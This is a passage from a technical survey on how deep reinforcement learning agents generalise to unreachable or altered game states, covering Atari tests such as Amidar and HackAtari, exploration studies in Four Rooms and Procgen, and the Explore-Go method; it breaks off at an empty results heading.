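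The agent sees the last four frames in greyscale and has five movement actions. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the score goes up, however large the increase. Its learning algorithm is DQN with three additions that were state of the art at the time. Prioritised replay trains more often on transitions that the network predicted badly. A dueling network estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, then combines them. Double Q-learning changes the learning target to

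$$r + \gamma\, Q_{old}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{new}(s',a')\big),$$

so that the current network picks the next action and an older copy estimates its value. When a single network does both jobs, the maximum favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high, and the values drift upwards.

The training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

### How to put the agent somewhere unfamiliar

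For the off-policy tests, Witty and colleagues needed states that the agent could reach but normally didn't. They used three methods, each time handing control to the agent after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps of play:

- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues picked 75 of the recordings that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took nine states from each.
- **Agent swaps.** Another trained agent, with a different network or more exploration in its training, played the first part of the game.
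- **Random actions.** The agent played the first part itself, then took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming.

The random actions probably disturb the agent least. On a straight horizontal stretch of track, only two of the five actions move the player, so after ten random actions it is typically about two steps from where it began. The random actions mainly delay the agent while the enemies move as usual.

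In each unreachable test, Witty and colleagues changed one thing before play began: they removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path, added a vertical track segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player on a random free tile away from the enemies. Changing only one thing makes a failure easier to explain than in the off-policy tests. After 500 steps of someone else's play, the player's position, the enemies and the filled segments all differ from what the agent is used to, and any of them could have caused the failure.

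A new starting position is unreachable, even though the player can walk all over the board, because walking fills the track. The test puts the player on the far side of an untouched board, but a player that walked there would have left filled segments behind it. The enemies will also have moved by the time a player fills one segment and walks back to its starting tile. In Four Rooms, walking does not change the board.

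The shifted enemy is a more doubtful case, because Witty and colleagues' description does not make clear whether the shift lasted. Tosch, Clary and colleagues point out in *Toybox* (2019), which describes a later simulator from the same laboratory, that moving an enemy has no lasting effect when enemies follow a timetable, because the enemy "teleports" to its next listed position. If Witty and colleagues changed only the enemy's position, the game was back in a reachable state one step later, but if they changed its place in the timetable, the shift lasted.

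### What the agent did

The agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started in a new place. In these cases it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had walked a single segment. It did better in off-policy states than in unreachable ones, where its episodes were consistently shorter and its predictions less accurate.

Neither change makes the game much harder. Filling four of the 88 segments removes less than 5 per cent of them. The benchmark agents, which trained on the altered games, still collected 77 per cent of the baseline reward with filled segments and 90 per cent with random starts.

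In the ordinary game, the agent's value estimates were close to the true values, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high. Double Q-learning didn't prevent this. It corrects a bias in learning from stored transitions, and the replay buffer holds none from unreachable states.

The overestimates were largest where the agent earned least. Witty and colleagues conclude that choosing good actions is correlated with judging states correctly. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the error is the predicted return minus the actual one. An agent that predicted 10 everywhere would have an error of 2 where it earned 8 and 8 where it earned 2. The result does show that the agent's predictions did not fall with its returns, so nobody could have used a low predicted value to tell that the agent was about to fail.

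Witty and colleagues also recorded the activations of the network's last layer, which it uses to compute Q-values, and measured how far each test state's activations lay from those of the training states. The agent did worse on test states that were further away, and the filled segments and moved starts were among the furthest. The network seems not to have recognised the new states at all, which is the opposite of policy confounding. This is a correlation over a handful of conditions, so it doesn't establish that the distance caused the failures.

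### Which changes to training helped

Witty and colleagues then tried to train a more robust agent using three ideas from ordinary machine learning: more data, more varied data and a smaller model.

More varied training data helped most. One agent took 50 random actions at the start of every training episode before going back to its normal exploration. It beat the baseline agent in every condition and collected nearly twice as much reward on the human starts and on all the unreachable tests. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the benchmark. But an agent that had lost nine tenths of its reward would still be missing four fifths of it after doubling its score. The gain on unreachable tests is interesting because random opening moves lead only to reachable states, so they would have taught a lookup-table agent nothing about a board with an extra segment.

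Longer training made the baseline agent slightly worse at coping with altered games. Witty and colleagues saved copies of the agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. The earlier copies earned less reward in the ordinary game but did a little better on the altered ones.

Smaller networks sometimes helped. Halving the fully connected layers, which combine the visual features into Q-values, gave the largest improvement of the three reductions tested. Removing one of the convolutional layers, which extract those features from the picture, also helped, especially when the change involved enemies.

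A last experiment tested whether the more robust agents had learned better visual features. Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of each network for 25 million steps in a version of the game where the enemies' movements depended on the track around them. This is a transfer test because the rules of the game change. The agents trained with more exploration showed no consistent advantage, so whatever made them more robust did not also make their features more useful for a new game.

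### How much one game can show

The study covers one game and one family of algorithms, and the abstract of the 2021 journal version by Witty and colleagues states that the analysis focuses on DQNs. They also seem to have trained only one agent of each kind, so some of the smaller differences, such as the effect of removing a layer, may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large drops when segments were filled or starts were moved.

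The fixed start and lack of randomness are a more serious limitation. An agent can score well in such a game by learning one long sequence of moves, and once exploration fades, it gains little from tracking the rest of the board. The failures might therefore be due as much to the training environment as to DQN.

Tosch and colleagues soon found a case where an agent coped better. They trained a PPO agent on their version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, then launched the ball at 72 different angles. The agent scored well at most of them, although its results varied a lot. A horizontal launch made scoring impossible because the ball never touched a brick. With vertical launches, the agent sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up and down without making progress.

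The same agent did less well when the bricks changed. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel to the top of the screen, where the ball can knock out many bricks quickly. They repeated this for every brick. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed for the remaining brick wherever it was, but this one kept hitting the ball to the same places regardless of the layout. It could return a ball from an unfamiliar angle, but it had not learned the tunnel strategy that people had credited to Breakout agents.

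### Later tests of altered Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six deep learning algorithms on 17 Atari games. They used a tool called HackAtari to change the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. Their agents trained for 200 million frames, or about 50 million actions. The game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. A memorised sequence of moves would not have worked with these repeats, so the study removes one of the main doubts about the 2018 result.

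Amidar was among the games, but the changes were only to its appearance. One drew the player as a paint roller and another drew the enemies as pigs. These are the typical scores, with the best and worst quarters of episodes left out:

| Agent | Original game | Player as paint roller | Enemies as pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| M-DQN (a DQN variant) | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN (a DQN variant) | 666 | 529 | 70 |
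| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA (a large-scale policy-learning method) | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |

No action can change the drawings, so these starts are unreachable. The best move is the same as before, yet four of the five agents lost about three quarters of their score or more. The change that lowered the score differed between agents. i-DQN coped with the paint roller and failed with the pigs, while PPO and IMPALA did the reverse. Testing only the pigs would therefore have made PPO look robust.

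These tests complement the 2018 experiment. Witty and colleagues changed the situation on the board but not how it was drawn, so their agent needed to choose different moves. Redrawing the same situation tests only whether the agent still recognises what it sees.

The study's changes to other games are more like the 2018 ones. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. People often don't notice a shift this small. IMPALA kept 90 per cent of its score with the one-pixel shift, and PPO kept all of its score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, but IMPALA's rose slightly. Agents often fail these tests, but even those that learn from pixels sometimes cope.

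Blüml and colleagues checked that the altered games were no harder by testing people rather than training benchmark agents. More than 120 volunteers each practised one game, played it again for a score, and then played an altered version. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, including Amidar with the paint roller. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. The volunteers always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice, but practice probably could not hide a change that made a game several times harder.

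In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the two exceptions, people also did worse when the maze changed, though much less so than the agents. DQN's score fell from 4,232 to between 333 and 602, depending on the maze, and PPO's fell from 7,225 to about 350. Changing the maze resembles changing the layout in Four Rooms, but the new mazes seem to come from the game's own later levels. If so, a player can reach them by clearing enough levels, but not with a score of zero, so the states are only just unreachable.

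In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in editable code, which allows changes that can't be made by overwriting a game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, not including Amidar, and the agents scored lower on most of the modified versions. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications don't meaningfully test generalisation, because they change the goal or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately. Only some of these changes produce unreachable states, since changing the rules makes the task a transfer problem.

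The most recent Amidar results are in a study of how to describe the game to the agent. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents that see pixels with agents that receive a list of objects and their positions. Some lists gave each object's position on the screen, and others gave its position relative to the player. One test moved the whole picture slightly within its empty border, and another put Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze. These are the mean scores for the pixel agents and for two kinds of object agent that share the same simple network design:

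| Test | Pixels | Screen positions | Positions relative to player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, original | 578 | 255 | 347 |
| Amidar, picture shifted | 22 | 91 | 305 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 3,907 | 2,399 | 3,643 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, picture shifted | 474 | 1,856 | 3,475 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 466 | 128 | 241 |

Pigs in Amidar again had little effect on the pixel agents, which scored 591, but shifting the picture ruined their play. The shift barely affected the agents with relative positions. If the player and an enemy both move three pixels to the right, the difference between their positions stays the same, so the agent receives exactly the same input as before, while the pixel agent receives a new one. A different maze changes the relative positions, and there the same agent lost more than nine tenths of its score.

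The 2025 and 2026 studies share several authors and come largely from one group, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so they are not fully independent. None of them repeats the Amidar tests with filled segments or moved starts. Derstroff and colleagues randomised the player's starting position in Kangaroo, and the pixel agents' mean score barely changed, from 6,188 to 6,006. Because walking leaves no trail in Kangaroo, a new start there is much closer to a state the agent could have met in training than a new start on an untouched Amidar board.

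## Does exploring the training layouts more widely raise scores on both parts?

In the Amidar tests, an agent that opened each training episode with random moves did better on altered boards, even though no moves could have produced those boards. In 2023 Weltevrede and colleagues studied this effect in Four Rooms, where they could list every reachable state. They varied how much their agents explored during training and tested the agents separately on reachable and unreachable contexts. More exploration raised both scores, while the training score hardly changed.

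### Five amounts of exploration

The agents were DQN agents that trained for 500,000 steps from the same 40 start states. The probability of a random action, $\epsilon$, fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.01 and stayed there for the rest of the run. The agents differed only in how long this fall took. On average, the five schedules give these numbers of random actions:

| Steps until $\epsilon$ reaches 0.01 | Random actions in the whole run | Share of all actions |
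|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 29,750 | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 54,500 | 10.9% |
| 200,000 | 104,000 | 20.8% |
| 300,000 | 153,500 | 30.7% |
| 500,000 | 252,500 | 50.5% |

Weltevrede and colleagues made the replay buffer large enough to hold all 500,000 steps so that the early exploration would not drop out of it. Each run took about eight minutes, which made it practical to train with 100 seeds per schedule.

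The scores came from the greedy policy, so random actions could not lower them. All five exploration schedules produced similar training returns. With more exploration, the agent chose the optimal move in a larger share of reachable states and succeeded more often in both reachable and unreachable test contexts.

A lookup-table agent would have gained nothing on the unreachable contexts, so the networks must have generalised from the extra reachable states to layouts absent from training. Some of what transferred may have been about goals rather than walls, because the unreachable contexts in this experiment reuse the training goals.

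### Sampling the buffer evenly

A replay buffer contains many copies of the transitions on an agent's usual routes and few copies of the rest. Ordinary sampling treats every copy alike, so the usual routes dominate training. In a second experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues gave every distinct pair of state and action in the buffer the same chance instead. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of copies of a pair, the two rules are

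$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{ordinary}}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{\sum_{s',a'} n(s',a')}, \qquad \Pr\nolimits_{\text{even}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\{(s',a') : n(s',a') \ge 1\}|}.$$

The 40 training contexts have at most 18,720 reachable pairs. If the agent has tried all of them and the buffer holds a million transitions, a pair tried only once appears in about one in every 3,900 batches of 256 transitions under ordinary sampling, compared with about one in every 73 under even sampling.

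Agents learned slightly more slowly with even sampling, so these runs lasted a million steps. Both kinds of agent explored on the longest schedule, with $\epsilon$ falling over the first 500,000 steps, and then played almost greedily for the remaining 500,000.

With ordinary sampling, the test scores began to fall once exploration had ended. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to the changing mix of data. After step 500,000, nearly all new transitions come from the agent's usual routes. If the buffer keeps everything, the share of random actions in it falls from about half at that step to a quarter by the end, so the agent trains on exploratory data less and less often. The DQN agents with small buffers in Suau and colleagues' grid-worlds got worse for a similar reason, but their buffers lost the old data entirely.

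Sampling evenly avoids this problem, because extra copies of a familiar transition don't make its pair more likely to be drawn. Agents trained this way kept improving until the end of the run. They finished ahead on both test sets and on the share of reachable states where they chose an optimal move, but behind on training return. Since both kinds of agent had the same exploration schedule, the result suggests that agents need to keep training on unusual states after finding them early on.

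The method would be hard to use outside a small grid. It depends on recognising when a state has occurred before, and a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly. If every pair in the buffer were unique, sampling distinct pairs evenly would be the same as ordinary sampling.

### Retraining part of the network

Weltevrede and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible for the better test scores. Their network has three convolutional layers, which process the maps, followed by four fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer, FC1, turns the output of the convolutional layers into 512 numbers, or features.

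They took agents trained on the shortest and longest exploration schedules and froze the convolutional layers and FC1, so that further training couldn't change them. They replaced everything after FC1 with one new linear layer:

$$\hat q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a,$$

where $h(s)$ stands for the 512 features, and the weights $w_a$ and $b_a$ are the only things left to learn. For three actions, that makes 3 × 513 = 1,539 numbers.

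The new layer learned from very narrow data, none of which came from deliberate exploration. Its buffer started with greedy play by the agents with the longest schedule, which by then were close to optimal on the training contexts. Learning from fixed recordings has its own difficulties, so the agent could also add up to 4,000 steps of its own play, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.

The retrained agents quickly regained the original training return, and they also regained the original test scores on both reachable and unreachable contexts. Agents with features from the longest schedule again did better than those with features from the shortest, although the last layer had learned from the same kind of narrow data in both cases. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that wider exploration improved the features, and that the better features explain the difference in test scores.

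For comparison, they froze only the convolutional layers and retrained FC1 along with the linear layer, because a linear layer placed directly on the convolutional layers could not learn anything. These agents did not quickly recover even the training return. This limits what the comparison shows about the convolutional layers, since an agent that hasn't yet relearned its training contexts will probably fail the tests too, however good those layers are.

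The recovery on reachable contexts could also come from memorisation. FC1 had trained on the explored states, and 512 features may be enough to store something close to the right answer for many of them, which a new linear layer could then read out. Memorisation can't explain the recovery on unreachable contexts, because FC1 had never trained on those states, so that recovery is better evidence that the features generalise.

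One layer after FC1 was enough, so the original network was evidently larger than the task required. Weltevrede and colleagues reran the main experiment with the smaller network. It chose optimal moves in more of the reachable states and scored higher on both test sets, and the gap between more and less exploration narrowed slightly. They suggest that the smaller network overfits less, which would be consistent with Witty and colleagues' finding that smaller networks sometimes performed better on altered Amidar boards. They still consider the larger network more realistic, since in practice nobody matches a network's size so closely to the difficulty of its task.

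### Workers that never stop exploring

Jiang and colleagues, also in 2023, tested exploration on much larger games. Besides their lookup-table experiments, they developed a method called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which sends the agent towards states where its predictions are uncertain because it has had little practice there.

The difficulty is that an agent can be uncertain for another reason. In Procgen, two levels may look the same at some moment and yet lead to different returns, and no amount of practice will remove that uncertainty. EDE tries to separate the two. Its network has $M = 5$ output heads, which share their lower layers but start from different weights and train on different batches. Each head predicts $N = 200$ quantiles of the return, which describe the whole range of likely outcomes instead of just the average. A wide range may simply mean that the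 game is unpredictable, but if the heads disagree about the same quantile, the agent probably needs more practice. EDE measures this disagreement by

$$\hat\sigma^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a) - \bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s prediction of quantile $j$, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average of the five heads.

Sixty-four copies of the agent, called workers, play at the same time. Worker $k$ chooses the action with the largest value of

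$$Q(s,a) + c_k\,\hat\sigma(s,a), \qquad c_k = \varphi\,\lambda^{1 + \alpha k/(K-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of workers. With the settings for Procgen ($\varphi = 30$, $\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 7$), the coefficient $c_k$ runs from 18 for one worker down to about 0.5 for another. These coefficients stay the same throughout training, so some workers keep seeking out uncertain states long after the agent can play the training levels well. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalised exploration. It is meant to prevent the problem that the ordinary buffer had in Four Rooms, where the agent lost what it had learned about states it rarely saw.

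#### Results on Procgen and Crafter

On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games for 25 million steps, with five seeds per game. They compared EDE with QR-DQN, the version of DQN it builds on, and with IDAAC, an extension of PPO that had the best Procgen results at the time. EDE's median test score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. Its mean score was about level with IDAAC's, although they tuned EDE only on Bigfish, while IDAAC was tuned separately for each game.

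The overall scores hide large differences between games. Each cell here gives the score on training levels, then the score on test levels:

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 21.8 / 18.5 | 27.5 / 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 3.2 | 15.9 / 13.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 38.6 / 37.0 | 46.9 / 49.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 / 8.4 | 11.5 / 9.5 | 1.1 / 0.7 |

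In Miner, EDE hardly learned the training levels, so its test score shows little about generalisation. In Heist, EDE did as well as PPO in training but worse in the test, which is harder to explain.

Both main parts of the method helped, but using the uncertainty estimate alone helped more than only varying the amount of exploration between workers, and the combination did best. The kind of uncertainty the agent pursued also mattered. DQN agents that explored according to their total uncertainty, including the part that practice can't remove, did worse than plain DQN.

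Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7 per cent. Rainbow, the DQN variant they had modified, scored 4.3; DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0; and LSTM-SPCNN, which uses a specialised and much larger network, scored 12.1. Crafter has no fixed set of training worlds, so it does not test whether an agent can generalise from a few contexts to new ones. The experiment also used a single worker, and so left out the equalised exploration. The result mainly shows that exploring by uncertainty helps an agent learn a varied game faster.

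The Procgen results have a related weakness as evidence about generalisation. In Bigfish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, EDE also beat PPO by a wide margin on the training levels, and an agent may do better on new levels simply because it has learned the game better. Jiang and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix. They compared seven algorithms and found that in many Procgen games, those with higher training scores also had higher test scores. They point out that exploration could help an agent both learn the game and generalise. In the Four Rooms experiment, which uses a far simpler game, the training return barely changed, so better training performance can't explain the higher test scores.

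### Does exploration help by improving the features?

Jiang and colleagues argue that generalisation depends partly on exploration. Much research treats it as a problem of representation learning, which means getting the network to compute useful features, but better exploration also raised the test score of a lookup table, which has no features. They got a similar result on a 7 by 7 grid where, during the test only, a gust of wind had a 40 per cent chance of blowing the agent two cells off course.

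Jiang and colleagues connect this to Procgen with a simplified version of Bigfish, in which the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In training, the quickest meal is above the agent, and a longer route down and to the right leads to another. A test level begins in a new state, but one move can take the agent to a state on that longer route. An agent that explored the route in training has learned what to do from there, while one that always swam upwards may swim into a large fish. They regard this benefit as separate in principle from representation learning, though they say more varied data may improve the features as a side effect.

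Weltevrede and colleagues (2023) used the frozen-layer experiment to trace the whole difference between their agents to the features. They noted that this seemed to contradict an earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' paper.

Weltevrede and colleagues returned to the dispute in *Training on Irrelevant States*. They reply that the lookup-table example is a reachable test. They read Jiang and colleagues as arguing that, in a neural network, an unreachable state can produce nearly the same features as a reachable one, so practice in the reachable state carries over. They respond that the network may learn to produce such features because it trains on more states. They now attribute the benefit on unreachable contexts to representation learning only "in part", a more cautious claim than they made in 2023.

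I think the two groups disagree less than they first appear to. To act well in an unreachable state, a network must give it features similar to those of familiar states that need the same action, and must have learned the right action for those features. Exploration can help with both. In Four Rooms, narrow data was enough to relearn the step from features to actions once good features were in place, so most of the benefit there seems to come from the features. That may not be true of Procgen, where a test episode can pass through states the agent has practised, as in the Bigfish example. The Delft analysis leaves out this case.

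### What has been found since 2023

Neither 2023 paper explained why exploring reachable states should help in unreachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledged this a year later and proposed an explanation based on data augmentation. Later experiments have clarified when this exploration helps.

One approach is to train new networks, the students, to imitate a trained agent, the teacher. The students don't learn from rewards, so a researcher can change the states they practise in without changing the policy they copy. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) first tests this on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The training contexts had four shoulder positions, each with its own starting pose, and the test used new shoulder positions, which no action could produce. Students that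 copied the teacher's movements in the four training contexts scored 0.39 on average in the test. Adding movements from random starting poses, with the same four shoulder positions, raised this to 0.49, while the training score fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14.

They did the same in Four Rooms with a PPO teacher that scored 0.92 on its training contexts and 0.74 on held-out ones. Students that practised in a wider range of states from the training contexts did significantly better on the held-out contexts than students that saw only the teacher's usual routes. Averaging the outputs of ten students improved the test score further. The best such group beat the teacher, using about 12 per cent more environment steps than the teacher's training had taken. The students could copy only the teacher's moves, so they must have generalised better from them, which supports the view that varied data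 improves what a network learns to recognise. Some of EDE's success may likewise come from averaging its five heads, although those heads share most of their layers.

Varied data helped only if the students had good moves to copy. In one dataset, half of the data came from an agent that explored without regard to the goal. Students trained on this dataset did well when they matched the teacher's action probabilities in each state, but considerably worse when they copied the recorded actions, because half of those actions were not the teacher's.

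*Training on Irrelevant States* reports a similar problem for agents that learn from rewards. Weltevrede and colleagues added a small fraction of random transitions to a DQN agent's buffer. The training score stayed almost the same and the score on unreachable contexts rose slightly, in line with the 2023 results. But the agent's predictions for the reachable states became less accurate.

The Delft group then tested equalised exploration in Four Rooms, with 200 training contexts and 20 seeds. The 50 workers had exploration coefficients ranging from 0.45 down to about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for ordinary DQN. These agents tried more reachable state-action pairs than agents trained with Explore-Go, the group's own method, which begins each training episode with a period of exploration, but they had a larger value error and did worse on unreachable contexts. Raising ordinary DQN's coefficient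 to 0.5 also increased exploration and made the buffer more varied, but again the predictions were no more accurate and the agents generalised less well than with Explore-Go. The comparison covers only one part of EDE, because the workers received a bonus for rarely tried actions instead of using the ensemble's uncertainty, and the full method might have done better.

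## Why can training on reachable states help on unreachable ones?

An agent could learn the best action in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones, as *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede et al., 2024) acknowledges. If a policy is optimal throughout $S_r$, it stays optimal there when its actions outside $S_r$ are replaced with arbitrary ones, so practice in $S_r$ can't show which of the two policies an agent has learned. Yet in the 2023 experiments, agents that explored their training layouts more widely did better in new layouts. The benefit must come from how a neural network applies what it learns to states it has never met.

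The Delft group argues that exploration helps by breaking misleading links between what the agent sees and what it should do. The group developed this idea over several versions of one paper, including *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation* (2025) and the current version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2026).

### A cross with four background colours

Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small cross-shaped grid-world. The goal is in the centre, and each of the four arms is two cells long. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. For example, moving right from the end of the top arm takes it to the right arm. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

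The agent trains in four contexts. In each one, it starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour (blue, green, red or magenta). In the blue context, the agent starts at the top and has to move down twice. It sees a 5 by 5 picture in which every cell has the background colour except the goal and the agent's cell. The tests use the same four starting positions on a white background. No action changes the colour, so every white state is unreachable.

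The cross has eight cells besides the goal, which makes 32 reachable states in the four colours. The shortest routes from the training starts pass through only eight of them, two in each colour. On those routes, the colour alone is enough to choose the best action. Over all the reachable states, it is no help:

$$\Pr(\text{down is best} \mid \text{blue}) = \begin{cases} 2/2 = 1 & \text{on the shortest routes} \\ 2/8 = 1/4 & \text{over all reachable states} \end{cases}$$

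The agent's position also predicts the best action, both on the shortest routes and everywhere else. An agent that trains only on those routes can therefore fit its data using either position or background colour. Colour is probably easier to learn, because a new background changes 23 of the 25 cells in the picture, while a move changes only two.

The colour rule doesn't help when the background is white. For example, an agent that always moved down on a white background would reach the goal from only one of the four starting positions.

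Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents for 50,000 steps, with 100 seeds. The agents became almost optimal in the four training contexts but did not reliably reach the goal on white. PPO learns mostly from the routes the agent currently takes, so its data narrows towards those eight states as the agent improves. Other PPO agents began each training episode with up to eight random moves, so they kept training on states all over the cross. They learned more slowly but ended with a similar training score, and they did significantly better on white.

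As in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own routine creates the spurious correlation. A lookup-table agent with enough practice would pass the T-Maze test, but it could not pass the test on white.

### Exploration as data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to a training set. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a network trained on both versions is less likely to rely on which way the cat faces.

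Weltevrede and colleagues argue that exploration does something similar. In the blue context, the agent starts on the top arm. In the green context it starts elsewhere, but it can walk to the top arm, where it sees the same picture in a different colour and the best action is still down. Once the agent has practised there in all four colours, colour does little to help its network choose an action. In the 2024 version, they make the argument more general. If the reachable states are grouped by their best action, then the more states from one group an agent trains on, the more likely its network is to ignore whatever differs between them.

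With ordinary data augmentation, a researcher has to choose the alterations and know that they leave the right answer unchanged. Exploration doesn't need this knowledge, because the environment supplies the extra states and the agent learns what to do in them.

In Four Rooms, the layout could play the same role as the colour. Suppose only one training context has a certain layout, and its best route leads up and to the right. The network could learn to head up and to the right whenever it sees those walls, regardless of where the agent is relative to the next doorway. Once the agent has trained from positions all over the layout, this rule no longer fits the data, because the same walls appear with every action. A rule based on the positions of the agent, the doorways and the goal fits all the training data and is more likely to work in a new layout. The comparison with colour isn't exact,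 since an agent can ignore colour but has to use the walls.

#### Where the argument could fail

An agent can fit all the training data and still give the wrong answer on white. A large enough network could store the 32 answers separately, or learn a rule that works for four colours and fails for a fifth. Weltevrede and colleagues concede that an agent trained on all the reachable states may generalise wrongly. They recommend training on as many of these states as possible because the agent has no information about how the test contexts are structured.

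The training contexts also have to differ in a relevant way. If all four had a blue background, the agent could explore every cell without seeing the colour change, and nothing in training would push the network to ignore colour. Exploration recombines the variation already in the training contexts, but it can't add new kinds of variation.

Weltevrede and colleagues extend their explanation from the coloured cross to more complex games by analogy. They cite research in which data augmentation, such as random cropping or mixing features, helped even when the altered examples didn't look like real data. This makes their explanation plausible for a game like Four Rooms, but it doesn't show that exploration acts as augmentation there.

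An altered copy is also most useful when it comes with the right answer. A mirrored photograph keeps its label, but an agent that reaches a new part of a layout has to learn for itself what to do there.

### Why extra exploration can make predictions worse

This problem appeared in Four Rooms when Weltevrede and colleagues added random transitions to a DQN agent's replay buffer. The agent's score on unreachable contexts rose slightly, but so did its value error.

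The reason lies in DQN's targets. DQN uses bootstrapping, which means the target for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is the reward plus the discounted value that the network itself predicts for $s'$. If the agent has never tried the best action in $s'$, the prediction for that action is only a guess.

Suppose a random move takes the agent to a state five actions from the goal. The best possible return from there is $0.99^4$, or 0.961, so the correct target for the move is 0.99 × 0.961 = 0.951. If the network wrongly predicts 0.99 for some action in the new state, the target becomes 0.980, which is about 0.03 too high. A wrong turn typically lowers the return by only about 0.02, so an error of this size can make a bad move look like the best one.

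The error then spreads to earlier states. Each step back multiplies it by $\gamma$, so about 90 per cent of it would remain after ten steps. A record of the agent playing on to the goal corrects the error, because the target for the final move is the reward of 1. However, an exploring agent often turns away before reaching the goal.

These errors would disappear with a lookup table and unlimited training. In a limited training run, an exploring agent may visit many states only a few times, so its value estimates for them are unlikely to be accurate.

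A wrong target can both help and hurt generalisation. Suppose the agent is on the top arm of the cross with a green background, and its target wrongly favours left over down. Training on this state may still weaken the link between green and the action that is best on the green context's usual route. But to fit the wrong target, the network has to learn a new spurious correlation, specific to the combination of green and the top arm. Weltevrede and colleagues expect the balance between the two effects to depend on the environment's input features. In the Four Rooms experiment, the benefit was slightly larger.

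### Explore-Go

Weltevrede and colleagues designed Explore-Go to train an agent on more reachable states while keeping its targets accurate. It changes only how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number of steps, $k$, at random between 0 and a maximum, $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, let an exploration policy control the agent. This policy ignores the goal reward and only seeks out unfamiliar parts of the environment.
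3. Leave these steps out of the agent's training data.
4. Treat the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode, and let the usual learning algorithm take over, including any exploration of its own.
5. Train the agent on what happens from then on.

Test episodes have no exploration phase. The name Explore-Go reverses that of Go-Explore, an earlier method in which the agent returns to an unusual state and explores from there.

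Apart from episodes that end during the exploration phase, the agent trains as if its start states came from the distribution

$$\tilde{p}_0(s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \Pr(s_k = s \mid s_0 \sim p_0,\ \pi_{explore}).$$

Because no action leads out of $S_r$, all these start states are reachable, and the agent never sees a new layout. But it now has to reach the goal from many more states. As it improves, more of its data consists of good routes from those states, which it can use to learn accurate values.

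The method also works with PPO, which needs data from its current policy, because all the data after the exploration phase comes from that policy. Only the start state is unusual. The kind of continuous exploration Jiang and colleagues use works only with off-policy algorithms such as DQN.

#### How it explores Four Rooms

The exploration policy in Four Rooms seeks a bonus,

$$\eta(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[N_e(s,a) = 1]}{\sqrt{N_g(s,a)}},$$

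where $N_e$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ during the current episode, and $N_g$ counts over the whole of training. The agent gets nothing for repeating an action in the same state within an episode, so it has no reason to go round in circles.

The DQN agents already learn one set of Q-values, $Q$, for the goal reward and another, $U$, for the bonus. An ordinary DQN agent takes the action with the largest $Q + \beta U$, with $\beta = 0.01$. In the exploration phase, Explore-Go takes the action with the largest $U$, so it needs no extra training. PPO has no separate values for the bonus, so a second PPO agent learns to explore from the steps that the main agent leaves out. This requires more computation but no extra steps in the environment.

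#### Results on new layouts

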